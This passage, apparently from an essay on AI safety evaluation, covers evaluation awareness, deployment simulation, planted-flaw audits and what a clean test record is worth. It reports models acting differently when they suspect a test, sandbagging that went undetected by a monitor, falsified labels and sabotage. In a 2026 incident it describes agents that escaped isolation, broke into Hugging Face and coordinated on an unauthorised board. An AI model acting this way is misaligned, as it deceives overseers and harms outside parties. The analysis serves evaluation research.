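Researchers have tried to avoid both problems by reading a model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to study six models whose internals are public. One prompt in each pair said the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers used the differences in each model's activity to build a probe, a simple formula that scores how test-like the model's activity is on any other prompt.

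They then tried the probe on real chats and on questions from a test of honesty. At the best layer of each model, the probe correctly ranked a randomly chosen chat and test question more than 70% of the time. But the text of at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the answer would show awareness. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a randomly chosen direction in the model's activity.

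The models may have noticed more than they wrote, or they may only have distinguished test questions from chats as kinds of text, without concluding anything about who was watching. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nobody knows on which prompts a model recognised that it was being tested.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply that missing information. They trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was in an evaluation, and not to discuss evaluations in its reasoning. They then applied three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, without using any information about what the sign meant. None of the methods could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

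The sign also roughly showed which tests this model recognised. It appeared on 99.7% of answers to a standard multiple-choice exam, 14.8% of answers to real chats, and only 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests. That last rate rose to 94.3% when the instructions stated that the requests were an evaluation. The model may sometimes have recognised a test without adding the sign, so these rates depend on how well the training worked. Still, they suggest that a model can recognise an exam without recognising a safety test.

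On some tests, models rarely mention testing. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so less than 5% of the time in every condition. A single rate of evaluation awareness for a model is therefore not very meaningful unless readers know which tests the model took.

### What models do when they recognise a test

There is good evidence that recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the task was an evaluation reduced the bias in almost every model and nearly eliminated it in Claude Opus 4.7. Schoen and colleagues found that adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly.

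Knecht and colleagues, whom Donnelly and colleagues cite, also added or removed such thoughts, but the answers of several publicly available models changed only slightly or not at all.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found both patterns in one model. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested, its rate of self-preserving choices hardly changed. The rate should have gone up if the model had been behaving well because it thought it was being tested. But when they altered the activity to increase that awareness, the rate fell from 56.7% to 39.9%.

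These results are compatible. Before the researchers intervened, only 0.8% of the model's answers contained words that suggested awareness, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. On this reading the test was sound because the model seldom recognised it, and the same test could mislead if a later model recognised it more often. (Altering a model's internal activity can also have side effects, so the drop to 39.9% may not all be due to awareness.)

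What the model thinks the test is for also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave a model risky requests and sorted its remarks about testing by what it thought the user was testing. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. An evaluator who saw only that the model had mentioned a test would not know whether the test understated or overstated the danger.

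A model might also do something harmful because it thinks its surroundings are simulated. In AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, described in the previous section, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had rightly concluded that no real project was at stake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. According to OpenAI, AISI does not yet know how much these suspicions influenced Astra. It also notes that other companies' models have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorised actions, so a model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation could still do real harm.

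*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by a poor simulation. If a request to disable a safety monitor makes a model suspect a test, the model will probably also suspect one when a real user makes the same request, so the test result would still be a fair guide to real use. Only suspicion caused by the simulation, for instance by a fake user or an implausible reply from a program, would disappear outside the test.

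### Tests that resemble ordinary use

If models recognise tests by their artificial details, evaluators can remove those details. To do this, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying information. They then cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. They call this deployment simulation.

With GPT-5.2, all three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real conversations. But in traditional tests of whether models misbehave, mentions of such a test appeared in the model's reasoning between 67 and 1,489 times as often as in real conversations.

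The method also predicted behaviour fairly well. The researchers forecast how common 20 kinds of misbehaviour would be in GPT-5.4, then compared the forecasts with its behaviour after release. They also made forecasts for earlier models whose records they already had. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from the previous model, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the subset of changes that they could also predict from a collection of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

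One forecast greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers blame differences between the technical set-ups of the simulation and the real service.

Deployment simulation is also unlikely to find rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. An evaluator could instead invent situations that tempt the model to cause a disaster, but real users rarely create such situations, so the invented ones are likely to look like tests. The two methods therefore cover different hazards, and a clean result from one is weak evidence that the hazards covered by the other are absent.

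Making a test more realistic can lower the rate of misbehaviour it measures. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests in which Google's Gemini models seemed to sabotage their work. When the testers made the test environment more realistic and gave the models fewer nudges to misbehave, the measured rate of sabotage fell almost to zero. The models may have been responding to the nudges, in which case the original tests overstated the danger.

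All this is hard to apply to a new model like Astra, which Apollo had three days to test. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its real inclinations, because it mentioned being tested so often and the testing period was so short. That conclusion is sensible because the test's sensitivity is unknown.

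OpenAI's simulation of how its staff use its coding tool gave somewhat firmer evidence. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra's advantage over Sol grew slightly, from 53% to about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. If Astra had looked better only because of the tests it remarked on, the advantage should have shrunk. But OpenAI could not exclude tests that Astra recognised without saying so.

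### Auditing models with planted flaws

Researchers can estimate the sensitivity of these tests by using a positive control. For an AI audit, one team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and another team then tries to find it.

In an early exercise of this kind, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three teams found it. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to measure sensitivity well, because the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

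In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable by using an AI system as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then listed ten guesses about what was wrong with it. It succeeded if any of them was right. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence from a clean audit would be if the audit never raised false alarms.

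| Models audited | Tools | Audits that found the flaw | A clean audit would multiply the odds of a flaw by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Conversation only | 35.5% | 0.65 |
| All | Best tool | 58.0% | 0.42 |
| Easiest type | Best tool | 86.6% | 0.13 |
| Hardest type | Average of all tools | 22.2% | 0.78 |

The models that were easiest to audit had learned their flaw from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing, while the hardest had learned it from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training. Nobody knows which type a naturally flawed model would resemble more, so the same clean audit could be quite good evidence that a flaw is absent or almost no evidence.

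The averages also hide blind spots. Some models were sceptical of laws to regulate AI, but only when the conversation turned to particular legislation. Using conversation alone, the auditor found this flaw in one run out of 16 on the easier models that had it. At that rate, ten more runs would have about a 48% chance of finding it at least once. With one of the better tools, the auditor found it in 15 runs out of 16, so here, as with hidden toxins, changing the method helps much more than repeating it.

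But an extra tool can make an audit worse. One tool altered models' internal activity to try to make them more honest, but it led them to admit to faults they did not have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

The benchmark does not measure specificity, because every model had a planted flaw and the auditor always had to give ten guesses. A real auditor must also decide whether there is anything to find. To learn how often an audit reports a flaw in a sound model, researchers would have to include models with no planted flaw and let the auditor report that it found nothing. Even that would be difficult, because ordinary models have odd habits that an auditor might reasonably report.

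Sheshadri and colleagues doubt that planted flaws are like natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly recognisable part of its internal activity, whereas a flaw that develops gradually in ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find. If natural flaws were half as easy to find as planted ones, the best tool would find 29% of them, and a clean audit would multiply the odds of a flaw by 0.71 instead of 0.42. But the auditor was a small model with a limited budget, so a stronger one might find more flaws.

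Positive controls can also measure how well a method detects sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify models that were underperforming on purpose, and questioning the models without access to their internals was not enough. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and found that it could do so without alerting a monitor designed to detect sandbagging. Neither result shows that a model sandbags without being trained or told to, but they do show that "no sandbagging detected" is weak evidence for an inability argument, which requires that the model fails because it lacks the ability to succeed.

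### Can a clean record be suspicious?

If a dangerous model might pass every test on purpose, an evaluator may start to see a perfect record as evidence of danger. Earl Warren reasoned this way in 1942 about the absence of sabotage. He was wrong, for the reasons given in the first section, but a more careful version of his argument is partly true.

Suppose an official thinks three possibilities are equally likely: a disciplined conspiracy that is waiting, a careless one that would have had an 80% chance of committing sabotage by now, and no conspiracy, in which case there would be no sabotage. The official then learns that no sabotage has occurred.

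| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplined conspiracy | 33% | 45% |
| Careless conspiracy | 33% | 9% |
| No conspiracy | 33% | 45% |

The probability of some conspiracy has fallen from 67% to 55%, so Warren was wrong to be more convinced that there was one. But a disciplined conspiracy has become more probable. If it would do ten times as much damage as a careless one, the expected damage has risen by about a quarter. The official could, without contradiction, be more worried about an attack while being less sure that anyone is planning one.

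The same thing happens with a model that has a 20% chance of being hazardous, if half of hazardous models recognise the test and adapt. After one clean result, the probability that the model is hazardous falls from 20% to 12.1%, but the probability that it is hazardous and hiding it rises from 10% to 11%. An evaluator should be reassured overall, but spend more of the remaining effort on methods that a hiding model could not easily fool.

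A clean record raises the total probability of hazard only if a hazardous model is more likely than a safe one to produce it. In Warren's case, people would have to commit sabotage on their own when there was no conspiracy to hold them back. A few angry individuals might, but anyone who relied on this would also have to treat small acts of sabotage as reassuring evidence that there was no conspiracy, and it is hard to imagine Warren accepting that.

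Whether an AI test meets this condition depends on how often safe models fail it. If nine in ten hazardous models adapt, a hazardous model passes the test in the first table 91% of the time, so a pass is suspicious only if more than 9% of safe models fail. This can happen with tests of minor overstepping, which even well-meaning models sometimes fail. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra tried to get around a low-stakes barrier in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. If a later model never did so, an evaluator could reasonably ask whether it had recognised the test. But developers also train models to respect such barriers, and successful training would produce the same result.

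An evaluator who finds clean records suspicious should say beforehand what result would reassure them. If no result would, there is no point in running the test.

### One break-in and many clean tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models on systems that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model, comparable in size to Sol and running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible.

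METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 AI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to work out how to get past a hacking test. In this case, taking a test seemed to encourage misbehaviour. A developer who worried only about models behaving too well in tests might not have expected this.

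The effect of such an event on a record of clean tests depends on the claim that the record supported. If the claim was that these models would never attack an outside company on their own initiative, it is now false, however many tests they had passed. If the claim was about how often models misbehave, one failure may matter little. With 10,000 independent clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. One failure in the same number of runs raises it to about 4.7 in 10,000. (The 700 agents should not count as 700 failures, because they shared a message board and influenced one another.)

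The break-in could also reduce confidence in the tests. Suppose an assessor thinks the share of hazardous models that recognise a test and adapt to it is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. By the formula at the start of this section, a clean result for a new model multiplies its odds of hazard by 0.55. Then another model that had passed the same test breaks into a company. A hazardous model would pass 19% of the time if the share is 10% and 91% of the time if it is 90%, so the probability that the share is 90% rises from 50% to 83%. A clean result for the new model now multiplies its odds by only 0.79, although neither the model nor its test has changed.

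This reasoning assumes that the offending model had a clean record, but the July models' record was not entirely clean. OpenAI's technical report lists two earlier episodes. In May, agents used a shared software store to communicate in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. To that extent, the problem was how people responded to warning signs, and more sensitive tests would not have solved it. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but METR (2026) says they focused mostly on 7–13 July, so outsiders must rely largely on the company's account of what came before.

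OpenAI says, based on tests done afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. That may well be true, and it matters to customers, who use the models only with safeguards. But the claim covers one known attack, so it is a positive control with a sample of one and doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against an attack nobody has seen yet.

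After the break-in, OpenAI built a test to look for the same behaviour. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, unauthorised target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Sol's result is a positive control, showing that the test can detect the behaviour in at least one model. Sol's reasoning sometimes discussed how the trap was built, so its high attack rate is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models always avoid a trap they suspect.

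Astra's clean result is therefore better evidence than a pass on a test that no model had ever failed, but it covers only two planted targets in one kind of task. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI added a statement that a rate of zero in this test does not establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in the real world.
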